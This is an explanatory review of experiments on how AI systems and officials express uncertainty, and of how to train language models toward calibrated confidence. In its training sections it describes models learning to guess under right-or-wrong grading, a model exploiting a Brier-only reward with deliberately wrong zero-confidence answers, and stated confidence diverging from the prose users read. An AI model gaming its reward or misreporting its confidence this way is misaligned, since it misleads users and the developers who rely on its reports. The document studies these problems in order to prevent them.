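Officials and journalists often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this on 4,249 people in four online experiments and on 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first experiment, some participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". Similar texts covered India's tigers and global temperatures. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with the vague caveat.

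Across all four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number very little, by 0.15 standard deviations, while a vague caveat lowered it by 0.55. The vague caveat also slightly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, and the range had almost no effect on trust in them. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since readers who thought the unemployment figure was exact should trust it a little less after learning that it isn't. But a vague caveat gives them no way to judge how much less.

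Van der Bles and colleagues found no measurable difference between how certain participants thought "116,000" and "an estimated 116,000" were, so an assistant that writes "an estimated 14 deaths" has probably not warned readers that the count is uncertain. Halving or doubling the width of a range also had little effect on how uncertain the number seemed. An assistant that gives a range should therefore say what it implies, for example that either candidate could still win.

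Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points out of seven, and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26.

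In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, about half read that COVID-19 was killing about 555 people a day there, and the rest read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding a range didn't significantly reduce trust in the numbers, but it also didn't make them seem less certain, so ranges may preserve trust partly because many readers ignore them.

The averages also hide disagreement between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, reports that in some studies between 25 and 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

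Researchers have done less to test specific statements of what is unknown. The closest case is an experiment that Kerr and colleagues describe, in which participants read an estimate of the UK's gross domestic product. Adding that statisticians would probably revise the estimate as new data arrived did not affect trust in the source. This caveat contains no numbers, but it gives a reason for the doubt, unlike "it could be higher or lower".

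### When a chatbot says it isn't sure

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, regardless of whether they were right.

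| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Half began "I'm not sure, but…" or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Half began "It's not clear, but…" or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |

Compared with unhedged answers, "I'm not sure" made people less likely to follow the AI and more likely to be right, but also less keen to use it again. "It's not clear" had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures.

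The benefit depended on the AI being wrong so often. When it was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0 per cent, a gain of 8.4 points. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 per cent, a loss of 3 points. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, hedging at random breaks even when:

8.4*w* = 3(1 − *w*), which gives *w* ≈ 26 per cent

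The estimates are noisy, so the true break-even point could be quite different. But the best chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' news test were wrong only about one time in 20, and at that error rate, hedging every answer would probably do more harm than good.

The two phrases also led people to explain the AI's doubt differently. About 21 per cent of those who saw "I'm not sure" blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often thought that the sources conflicted or that the question was hard. This matters when a fact is unresolved. On election night, "I'm not sure who won" suggests that somebody else knows. "Nobody knows yet who won" is accurate, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that impersonal wording may be less effective at making people cautious.

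Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often readers rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96 per cent when it began "I am certain it's". Many readers apparently treat "I'm not sure, maybe" as no answer, so it is a poor way to introduce a claim that is 60 per cent likely to be true.

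Readers also need to know which answers to doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants had more confidence in the right one only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the models' ordinary wording didn't convey.

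Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at spotting errors. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants were better at judging how reliable the answers were, but they didn't answer the multiple-choice questions any more accurately themselves.

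More detailed warnings don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three uncertainty displays on 192 people answering medical questions. Highlighting individual words made participants agree with the AI more often. Showing a score for each step of the reasoning made them check outside sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

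Kim and colleagues may have found a benefit because their participants could check other sources. After a first-person hedge, the share who reported doing their own internet search rose from 23 to 34 per cent. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only the model's answer and their own knowledge. But Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could also search, so access to other sources isn't enough by itself.

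### Refusals

People tend to prefer a wrong answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people in the United States to rate 18 AI responses each. Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though participants rated them as less accurate than true ones. An assistant trained to maximise satisfaction may therefore learn to guess.

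When two of the system's 18 responses were refusals, adding a reason ("as I found conflicting information" or "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information") raised participants' satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of five. With four refusals, the increase was too small to be statistically significant. Participants thought the system's other answers were no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

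Every question in this experiment had a known answer, so each refusal was a failure to help. Users might be more forgiving if nobody knew the answer. The refusals also contained no links, so the experiment didn't test how people would react to one that linked to an election office's website.

Refusing whenever a model's confidence is low also withholds correct answers. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence signals don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to avoid this. To cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent, a model that gets 75 of 100 questions right would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

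### What does "likely" mean?

In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior intelligence official, later asked colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Kent proposed giving such phrases fixed numerical meanings, and several organisations now do this, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets out three of the four scales below, and the fourth is the US intelligence standard.

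| Organisation | "Likely" | Next step up |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |
| EFSA | 66–90% | "Very likely", 90–95% |
| NATO intelligence | 60–90% | "Highly likely", over 90% |
| US intelligence | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% |

A US intelligence analyst would call an event with a 58 per cent chance "likely", but the IPCC would not. An assistant that repeats the word from an official report should therefore also give the number or say whose scale the report uses.

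Most readers have never seen these scales and supply their own meanings. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people's interpretations of IPCC terms matched the IPCC's definitions poorly, and that showing them the definitions helped only slightly. Readers tended to take high probabilities as lower than intended and low ones as higher.

Readers are more likely to interpret a probability word as intended when the number appears beside it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran an experiment with 924 people to compare ways of presenting the US intelligence scale. Readers' interpretations matched the scale 66 per cent of the time when the text included the range, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", and 32 per cent of the time when the text gave no guidance. Putting the definitions behind a link made little difference.

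Context also changes what a word means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, notes that people give the same phrase a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. Even experts do this. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less when it described the chance of triggering an avalanche, including one who put it at 8 per cent. Successful recounts are also rare, so readers might take "likely" to mean a lower chance there than in a weather forecast.

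Two phrases that seem equivalent can also give different impressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared language models with average human interpretations from 20 earlier studies. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 per cent, not 100. In a race between Cole and Rivera, "Cole is unlikely to win" therefore makes Rivera's chances sound 15 percentage points better than "Rivera is likely to win" does.

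"Possible" is probably the worst word for a disputed fact, because some people take it to mean that something can't quite be ruled out, while others take it to mean nearly an even chance. The average human interpretation is about a 37 per cent chance, compared with about 51 per cent for the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested.

### Do a model's hedges match its confidence?

The models in that test gave most words other than "possible" roughly the same values as people do, though usually somewhat higher. But a model can give a word the usual meaning and still use it at the wrong time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions to see whether each model at least used its hedges consistently. If a model always said "perhaps" when it was 90 per cent confident, a reader could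 learn what it meant, even though the usage would be odd.

Liu and Cohan measured a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times. If 8 of 10 new answers were compatible with the sentence, the model's confidence was 80 per cent. They then averaged the model's confidence across all sentences containing a particular hedge, such as "I think", and used that average to predict its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

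The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on the same kind of question, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on other kinds. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" often gave the reader little information. The models ranked their hedges fairly consistently across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. Larger models were more consistent but no better at distinguishing one hedge from another.

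For now, readers can learn more from whether an answer hedges than from which words it uses to hedge. Numerical confidence ratings aren't a reliable substitute. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent, regardless of how good their explanations were. Developers can try to fix this in training. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches levels of model confidence to hedges that people generally interpret the same way.

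Even if a model's wording matched its confidence perfectly, it could still mislead users about unresolved facts, because a model can be consistently wrong. If its training data ended on 25 November, it might name Schimmel as the winner of Ohio's District 44 ten times out of ten. By Liu and Cohan's measure it would be 100 per cent confident, and plain wording would express that confidence faithfully. Users would still need a hedge, and the model would have to base it on the date because its answers would show no doubt.

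### Evasion, false balance and false closure

Critics say hedging lets an assistant avoid commitment. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected this, and one thought the AI hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". The criticism applies to vague hedges and refusals when the assistant could have been more specific. "The situation is still developing" would suit almost any news story, so it gives the user no information about this one. But an assistant that says "six people are missing" isn't avoiding commitment, because the claim could prove false. Anthropic's constitution also condemns deliberate vagueness, though readers can't see the motive behind an answer and can only judge whether it is informative.

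Even a precise-sounding answer can create false balance by presenting a weak claim alongside a strong one without saying which has better support. "The county says Fournier won, but others dispute this" would be accurate even if only one blogger disagreed. "It's possible that fraud changed the result" is worse, because some readers will take it to mean the chance is close to even. An assistant can avoid this by saying how much evidence there is or how many votes are in question, as with Minnesota's 152 challenged ballots.

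The opposing criticism is that confident answers present open questions as settled. It applies to flat assertions, especially long ones, and has stronger experimental support than the other two criticisms. People who saw unhedged answers from Kim and colleagues' AI were right 33 per cent of the time on the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 65 per cent for people with no AI. Some readers may be more vulnerable. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, participants who strongly disliked uncertainty were worse at telling true answers from false ones.

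None of these experiments measured false balance, so the evidence can't show that hedging is harmless. It does suggest that removing hedges is the wrong way to fix bad ones. An assistant can avoid all three faults by plainly stating what is established and expressing doubt only about what is unresolved: "Fournier leads by 312 votes in the corrected count, and a recount is still to come."

### Elections, trials and crises

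Most of these experiments used medical questions, trivia or official statistics. The chatbot studies all had answer keys, so they provide little direct evidence about unresolved facts. The experiments on statistics are more relevant, because nobody knew the exact unemployment figure or COVID-19 death rate.

For elections, the most relevant test is van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration to the UK, a subject that divides public opinion. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less but reacted to ranges and caveats in the same way as everyone else. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to vote counts, which decide who takes office. Van der Bles and colleagues also cite research showing that people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected how they interpreted ranges on those subjects. Supporters of a trailing candidate might likewise focus on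 the end of the range that favours their side.

Kerr and colleagues' studies come closest to crisis conditions, because participants were reading current figures about a disease that threatened them. But the researchers asked how much people trusted a number, not whether they would leave home. A vague caveat that slightly reduces trust in a statistic could do much more harm if it made someone ignore an evacuation order.

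No experiment here covers trials, and the advice to use numbers suits them badly. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* urges the IPCC to say "more likely than not" more often, partly because courts use the same standard. That standard suits a civil case, but if an assistant said that a defendant was "more likely than not" guilty of murder, many people would hear a guilty verdict, when evidence that weak should lead to an acquittal. It is safer for the assistant to state specifically what the evidence is and what stage the case has reached.

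Readers' responses also depend on the setting. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that experiments isolate the effect of one cue, whereas real conversations contain many at once. An answer about a recount might include a hedge, a range, five links and three paragraphs of explanation, and the length alone could make it more convincing.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedge worked partly by prompting people to look for the answer. When a fact is still unresolved, as on election night, there may be no answer to find, so the hedge has to persuade people to wait and check again later. All of these experiments measured reactions at the time of reading, so they can't show whether someone who read "14 deaths, and six people are missing" would trust the assistant more when the toll reached 19 than someone who had read only "14 deaths".

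## How can a model be trained to give calibrated answers?

A model's confidence can be quite accurate after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to predict text and its developer hasn't started grading its answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after this stage. The match was worse after *reinforcement learning*, probably because of the grading. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, a grader scores them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

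### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most automatic graders give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model with even a 5 per cent chance of being right can expect a higher score from guessing than from abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but under its instructions that may still score lower than a fair answer containing an invented fact. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

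Human graders add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that automatic graders built from their ratings reproduce this preference. Nahar and colleagues' participants liked false answers better than refusals, so their ratings would have taught a model to guess rather than decline to answer. Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, argues in a talk with the same title as their paper that treating "I don't know" as an error destroys calibration.

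Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how sure it needs to be, and deducting points for errors to match. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right gains from answering only if:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*

At a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model is 70 per cent sure, answering scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At a threshold of 50 per cent, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering scores an average of 0.4 points and the same model should answer.

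These penalties make abstaining worthwhile, but they give the model only two options, to answer or to abstain. An assistant that is 70 per cent sure who won a race should be able to tell the user that, so the grader has to score the assistant's stated probability.

### The Brier score

A *proper scoring rule* scores probabilities so that a forecaster does best by stating its true belief. A standard example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better.

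Suppose a model's actual estimate of the probability that Rivera won is 70 per cent. If it states 70 per cent, the penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if Rivera won and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if Rivera lost. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 100 per cent, the penalty is 0 if Rivera won and 1 if Rivera lost, so the expected penalty is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected Brier penalty | Expected right-or-wrong score |
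|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | – | 0 |

Right-or-wrong grading gives an answer the same score whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. If human raters also prefer confident answers, training will push the stated confidence towards 100 per cent.

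A model that assigns a claim probability *p* and states *q* has an expected penalty of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the penalty for misstating its probability. The second depends on the model's uncertainty and can shrink only if the model gets better evidence or reasons better about the evidence it has.

### Rewarding calibration

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) built the Brier score into reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how it could be wrong and a confidence figure. The grader gives 1 point if the answer matches the key, then subtracts the Brier penalty whether or not it matches. A right answer at 70 per cent confidence scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one scores −0.49. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time averages 0.49 points if it states 70 per cent and only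 0.40 if it always states 100 per cent.

Without the point for a right answer, a model could exploit the Brier score. It could answer "Napoleon" to every question about an Ohio election, state 0 per cent confidence, and never be penalised. With the point, that strategy scores 0, while an answer that has a chance *p* of being right, given with confidence *p*, scores *p*² on average. The model therefore does best to give its most probable answer and state its confidence honestly.

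Some other proper scoring rules would bring the problem back. The logarithmic score, for instance, has no upper limit on its penalty. A model with a 50 per cent chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0 per cent confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. They then measured calibration error, where 0 is perfect, by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

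| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond text prediction | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty, without changing its reward, lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The untrained model was poorly calibrated, unlike GPT-4 in OpenAI's measurements, probably because it had to state its confidence in words, whereas researchers read GPT-4's internal probabilities.

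The right-hand column shows less encouraging results for unfamiliar kinds of question, where even the better model's confidence was off by an average of 21 percentage points. Its confidence figures for contradictory answers also sometimes added up to more than 100 per cent. All the questions had settled answers, and none of the tests covered live news, so a developer can't assume that this training would carry over to recounts or casualty figures.

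### Making confidence follow the evidence

An answer about an unresolved fact has to change as evidence arrives, which ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time with one document and 80 per cent with two. If it always states 50 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated across the two situations but doesn't help the user tell them apart.

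In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (October 2026), Li, Shung and Stadie describe a way to train a model to give calibrated answers. They prepared several versions of each problem, with different pieces of the evidence missing, and had a model answer each version ten times to measure how often it was right. They then asked the model, before it answered, to choose between answering now and seeking more information, and trained its probability of choosing "answer" to match its share of right answers on that version.

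The method lowered the Brier score by 20 to 60 per cent for four models on medical diagnosis and multi-step factual questions. Training only on problems with complete evidence worked less well on every measure. One set of questions required three paragraphs, each answering a step that led to the next. With only the first two, the model answered correctly 6 per cent of the time before training, but its confidence was 0.71. Training lowered that confidence to 0.16.

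A medical case shows the difference between suggestive and decisive evidence. A newborn had a blocked bowel, and an X-ray was consistent with Hirschsprung disease but also with other causes. Only a biopsy could confirm the diagnosis. The untrained model was at least 96 per cent confident whatever evidence it had, while the trained model was about 51 per cent confident with the X-ray and 97 per cent with the biopsy.

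The Ohio count had a similar structure. After 23 November, ten more articles repeating Schimmel's 40-vote margin would have added no evidence, while one county notice on 1 December changed the answer. Training on dated versions of past counts might teach a model to recognise such a notice.

But the missing evidence in Li and colleagues' tests always existed. On election night, a model can't find the next day's count by searching, so it would need a third option, "wait". The training data would then have to show when an official body was due to report. Li and colleagues also needed an answer key to calculate the targets, so their method can't train a model directly on questions that are still open.

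### Revising forecasts when news arrives

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests how news changes a model's forecasts. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each with a yes-or-no question and a news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and can revise their forecasts as often as they like. Each model gave a forecast before and after seeing the news, and the paper compares the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's.

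When the six models stated their confidence, they moved in the same direction as the crowd, or stayed still when it did, only 22 to 35 per cent of the time. Their changes were usually too small. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should raise, lower or not affect the forecast, the best model matched the crowd 49 per cent of the time. Also giving that model all the earlier news lowered the figure to 44 per cent. Showing models the crowd's forecast didn't measurably help either.

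The rating scale may explain part of the poor result. The models had to choose a whole number from 1 to 10, so they could not express a rise from 60 to 62 per cent, but the test counted even a tiny move by the crowd as a change. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and much less capable than current ones. EvolveCast is now more useful as a test design than as evidence of what the best models can do.

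### Learning from what happened later

Developers can train a model to give calibrated answers by using the outcomes of real events as labels. A developer takes a question such as "Will the recount change the winner?", gives the model only documents from before the recount, and asks for a probability. Once the result is known, the developer rewards the model based on its Brier score, which measures how far the probability was from the outcome. Nobody has to decide how confident the model should have been. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the probability was right, but the errors average out over many questions.

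*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel et al., 2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters this way, using prediction-market questions and news headlines. The model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1 and considerably better calibrated. Lightning Rod (2026), a company that sells forecasting models, says customers can train its small model for a particular subject, though a vendor's announcement is weak evidence of how well that works.

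AI forecasting had become very good by late 2026. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on a scale where 0 means they did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was far too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters. Individually, though, four of the professionals still beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the best bots' results are a poor guide to how the average bot performs.

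Other comparisons had similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were probably level with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots then held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

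These results show that a machine can turn incomplete evidence about real events into good probabilities, but not that an ordinary assistant does so when somebody asks who won. The leading systems are mostly specialised, although Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Forecasting contests also use carefully worded questions with an agreed way to settle them. Questions such as "Did he do it?" often don't meet those conditions, and Alexander notes that researchers still need to learn how much performance falls on other kinds of question.

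### Where the labels go wrong

Unresolved facts cause five problems for training data, and better scoring rules alone won't solve them.

A later outcome can be the wrong answer to a question asked before that outcome was known. Suppose a developer collects questions about Ohio's District 44 in December and uses "Fournier" as the correct answer to all of them. For a question asked on 24 November, the grader would mark "Schimmel won the certified count by 40 votes, and a recount could change that" as wrong and reward "Fournier won", which no evidence available that day supported, so training on such labels would teach the model to guess.

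Yuan and colleagues compared models with the crowd instead of the outcome because they thought that scoring against outcomes would penalize honest uncertainty. This objection is overstated for probabilities. An honest forecaster sometimes receives a large penalty, but under a proper scoring rule no other strategy does better on average. The objection is much stronger for statements such as "no winner yet", which are either true or false on a given date. The crowd's forecast is less noisy than a single outcome, but a model that learns from it will also learn the crowd's mistakes.

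Evidence from after that date can also leak into training. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to describe Twitter as if it were 1 May 2015. Models often mention Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company. Telling models to "Use only information available before" a date produced fewer such leaks than telling them to "Assume today is" that date, and both instructions worked better before the question than after it.

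Ding and colleagues then trained two models to judge whether a given answer was possible on a given date. The same answer could be acceptable for one date and not for another, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising good answers. The training reduced leaks by 42 percentage points in one model and 38 in the other. However, for questions about a single event, the test counts any answer that matches the later outcome as a leak, so it can't distinguish a good forecast from hindsight.

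Leaked outcomes teach a model to be overconfident and to rely on information from after the date of the question. If it has already seen the result, it will be right nearly every time, and the Brier score will reward it for near-certainty even when the evidence available at that date supports only 60 per cent confidence. Using only events after the knowledge cutoff prevents the model from remembering the outcome, but retrieved pages can still reveal it. A news story dated 2 December, for example, may contain a correction that the publisher added on 5 December. Developers therefore need copies of pages saved before the outcome was known.

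Questions that never resolve provide no outcome to train on. Yuan and colleagues left out questions that Metaculus had marked as ambiguous, which is sensible for a test but can bias training. For example, criminal cases that reach a verdict quickly probably have stronger evidence than cases that stay unsolved for decades, so a model trained only on the quick verdicts could become too confident about the unsolved cases. Expert surveys can partly substitute for the missing outcomes, but a model trained on the scientists' average of 77 per cent for a natural origin of COVID-19 would learn their opinion, not how often such claims prove true.

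A question's resolution date can be misleading because the event that settled it may have happened earlier. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) labels questions by the date Metaculus recorded a resolution or annulment, not the date of the event. If a model answers between those dates, its training label should reflect what people already knew. Otherwise, the grader may mark an up-to-date answer as premature.

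Finally, the official outcome may be wrong. If officials were wrong in a random 2 per cent of cases, a model that learned from their decisions would give a probability of about 97 per cent where the evidence justified 99. That error is small, but official errors aren't always random. A model trained on the election results declared by Venezuela's electoral council would have learned to predict the council's declarations, while Polymarket's payout on one of those elections would have supplied the opposite label. A training set has to specify whether each question is about what happened or what an official body will declare.

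### A two-part target

A single label can't cover both official status and underlying fact. One solution would be to train the model to report the official status exactly and to give a probability for the underlying fact where the evidence supports one. None of the training methods described above trains a model to do both.

| | Official status | Underlying fact |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | Who has declared what, when, and which steps remain | A probability for a precisely worded claim, or a statement that the evidence doesn't support one |
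| What counts as correct | The record as it stood on the date of the question, including "no decision yet" | The best later evidence of what happened, including corrections of official errors |
| Data needed | Dated notices, certificates, charges and court rulings, with a record of each change | Copies of the evidence from that date, and later outcomes |
| Score | Right or wrong, with separate marks for the body, date and remaining steps | Brier score |

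For 2 December in Ohio, the model might report that Lucas County had certified Schimmel, but that the county's amended totals put Fournier 312 votes ahead and a recount was still to come. It might also give a 97 per cent probability that Fournier had received more valid votes. The grader could check the first part against that day's documents. After the recount, it could score the second part as (1 − 0.97)² = 0.0009, a very small penalty. The claim that Fournier would take the seat would need a separate probability.

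The training questions about status need to include plenty of settled cases as well as open ones. If most were still open, a model could score well by always answering that nothing had been decided, and would then describe finished elections as unresolved. Much of the data already exists in public records, but somebody has to reconstruct what each record contained on each date, which can't be done from a database that overwrites "charged" with "convicted".

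Deciding when the evidence supports a probability is harder. A fixed penalty for withholding a figure would encourage the model to withhold probabilities near 50 per cent. If the penalty were 0.21, the model would do best to withhold every figure between 30 and 70 per cent, because its expected Brier penalty for giving one would be higher than 0.21. Yet a nearly finished count can be close to 50–50, and users would benefit from knowing that.

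A better rule might be for the model to give probabilities only where its earlier ones on similar, resolved questions proved calibrated, and to describe the evidence in words for other questions. That would probably allow probabilities for recounts, which produce many comparable cases. It would rule them out for whether a particular suspect committed a murder, where a number could also prejudice a trial. The model would leave some useful probabilities unstated, and people would disagree about which cases are similar enough.

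### Hedging everything

A developer who measures only calibration can get a model that hedges every answer equally. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can achieve perfect calibration by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

The Brier score, where lower is better, penalises a model for giving every answer the same confidence when some are more likely to be right than others. Suppose that half of the model's answers are 90 per cent likely to be right and the other half 30 per cent. The model would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 60 per cent for every answer, but users couldn't see which answers to trust. They could if it stated 90 or 30 per cent where each applies, which is also perfectly calibrated and lowers the average score from 0.24 to 0.15.

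The opposite fault, near-certainty about everything, is common too. Matta and colleagues asked a reasoning model 1,500 factual questions and found that the confidence it stated in words was nearly always close to 100 per cent, whether it was right or wrong. Counting how often it repeated the same answer in 16 attempts gave a much better measure of confidence. By that measure, the model became less confident on 31 per cent of two-step questions after the researchers gave it the answer to the first step, although this could only make the question easier. An assistant with that fault might become less sure who won an election after learning the final count in one county.

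### Numbers that don't match the prose

Damani and colleagues' grader scores a confidence figure in a separate field, and nothing in the reward checks the sentence that a user reads. A model could put 60 per cent in that field and still write "Rivera won" without losing points. If the product then hid the field, the reader would get no benefit from the training. This risk is more than theoretical, because Liu and Cohan found that models choose between "perhaps" and "probably" almost without regard to their confidence.

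One remedy is to score the impression that the wording gives. Damani and colleagues describe earlier work by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues in which a second model, the "listener", infers how confident an answer is, and the first model's reward depends on that inference. For unresolved facts, the listener could also infer which official status the answer describes. If it infers from "Schimmel won the certified count" that the race is over, the answer needs clearer wording. A listener model may interpret hedges differently from people, so developers would need to check its interpretations against those of human readers.

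### Calibration that doesn't last

Later training can undo earlier gains in calibration. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the right-or-wrong reward raised calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.40 to 0.46. The same could happen if a developer trained a model for calibration and then trained it on coding with a right-or-wrong grader, or on ratings from people who like confident answers. Keeping some calibration-scored questions in every stage should help, though Damani and colleagues didn't test this.

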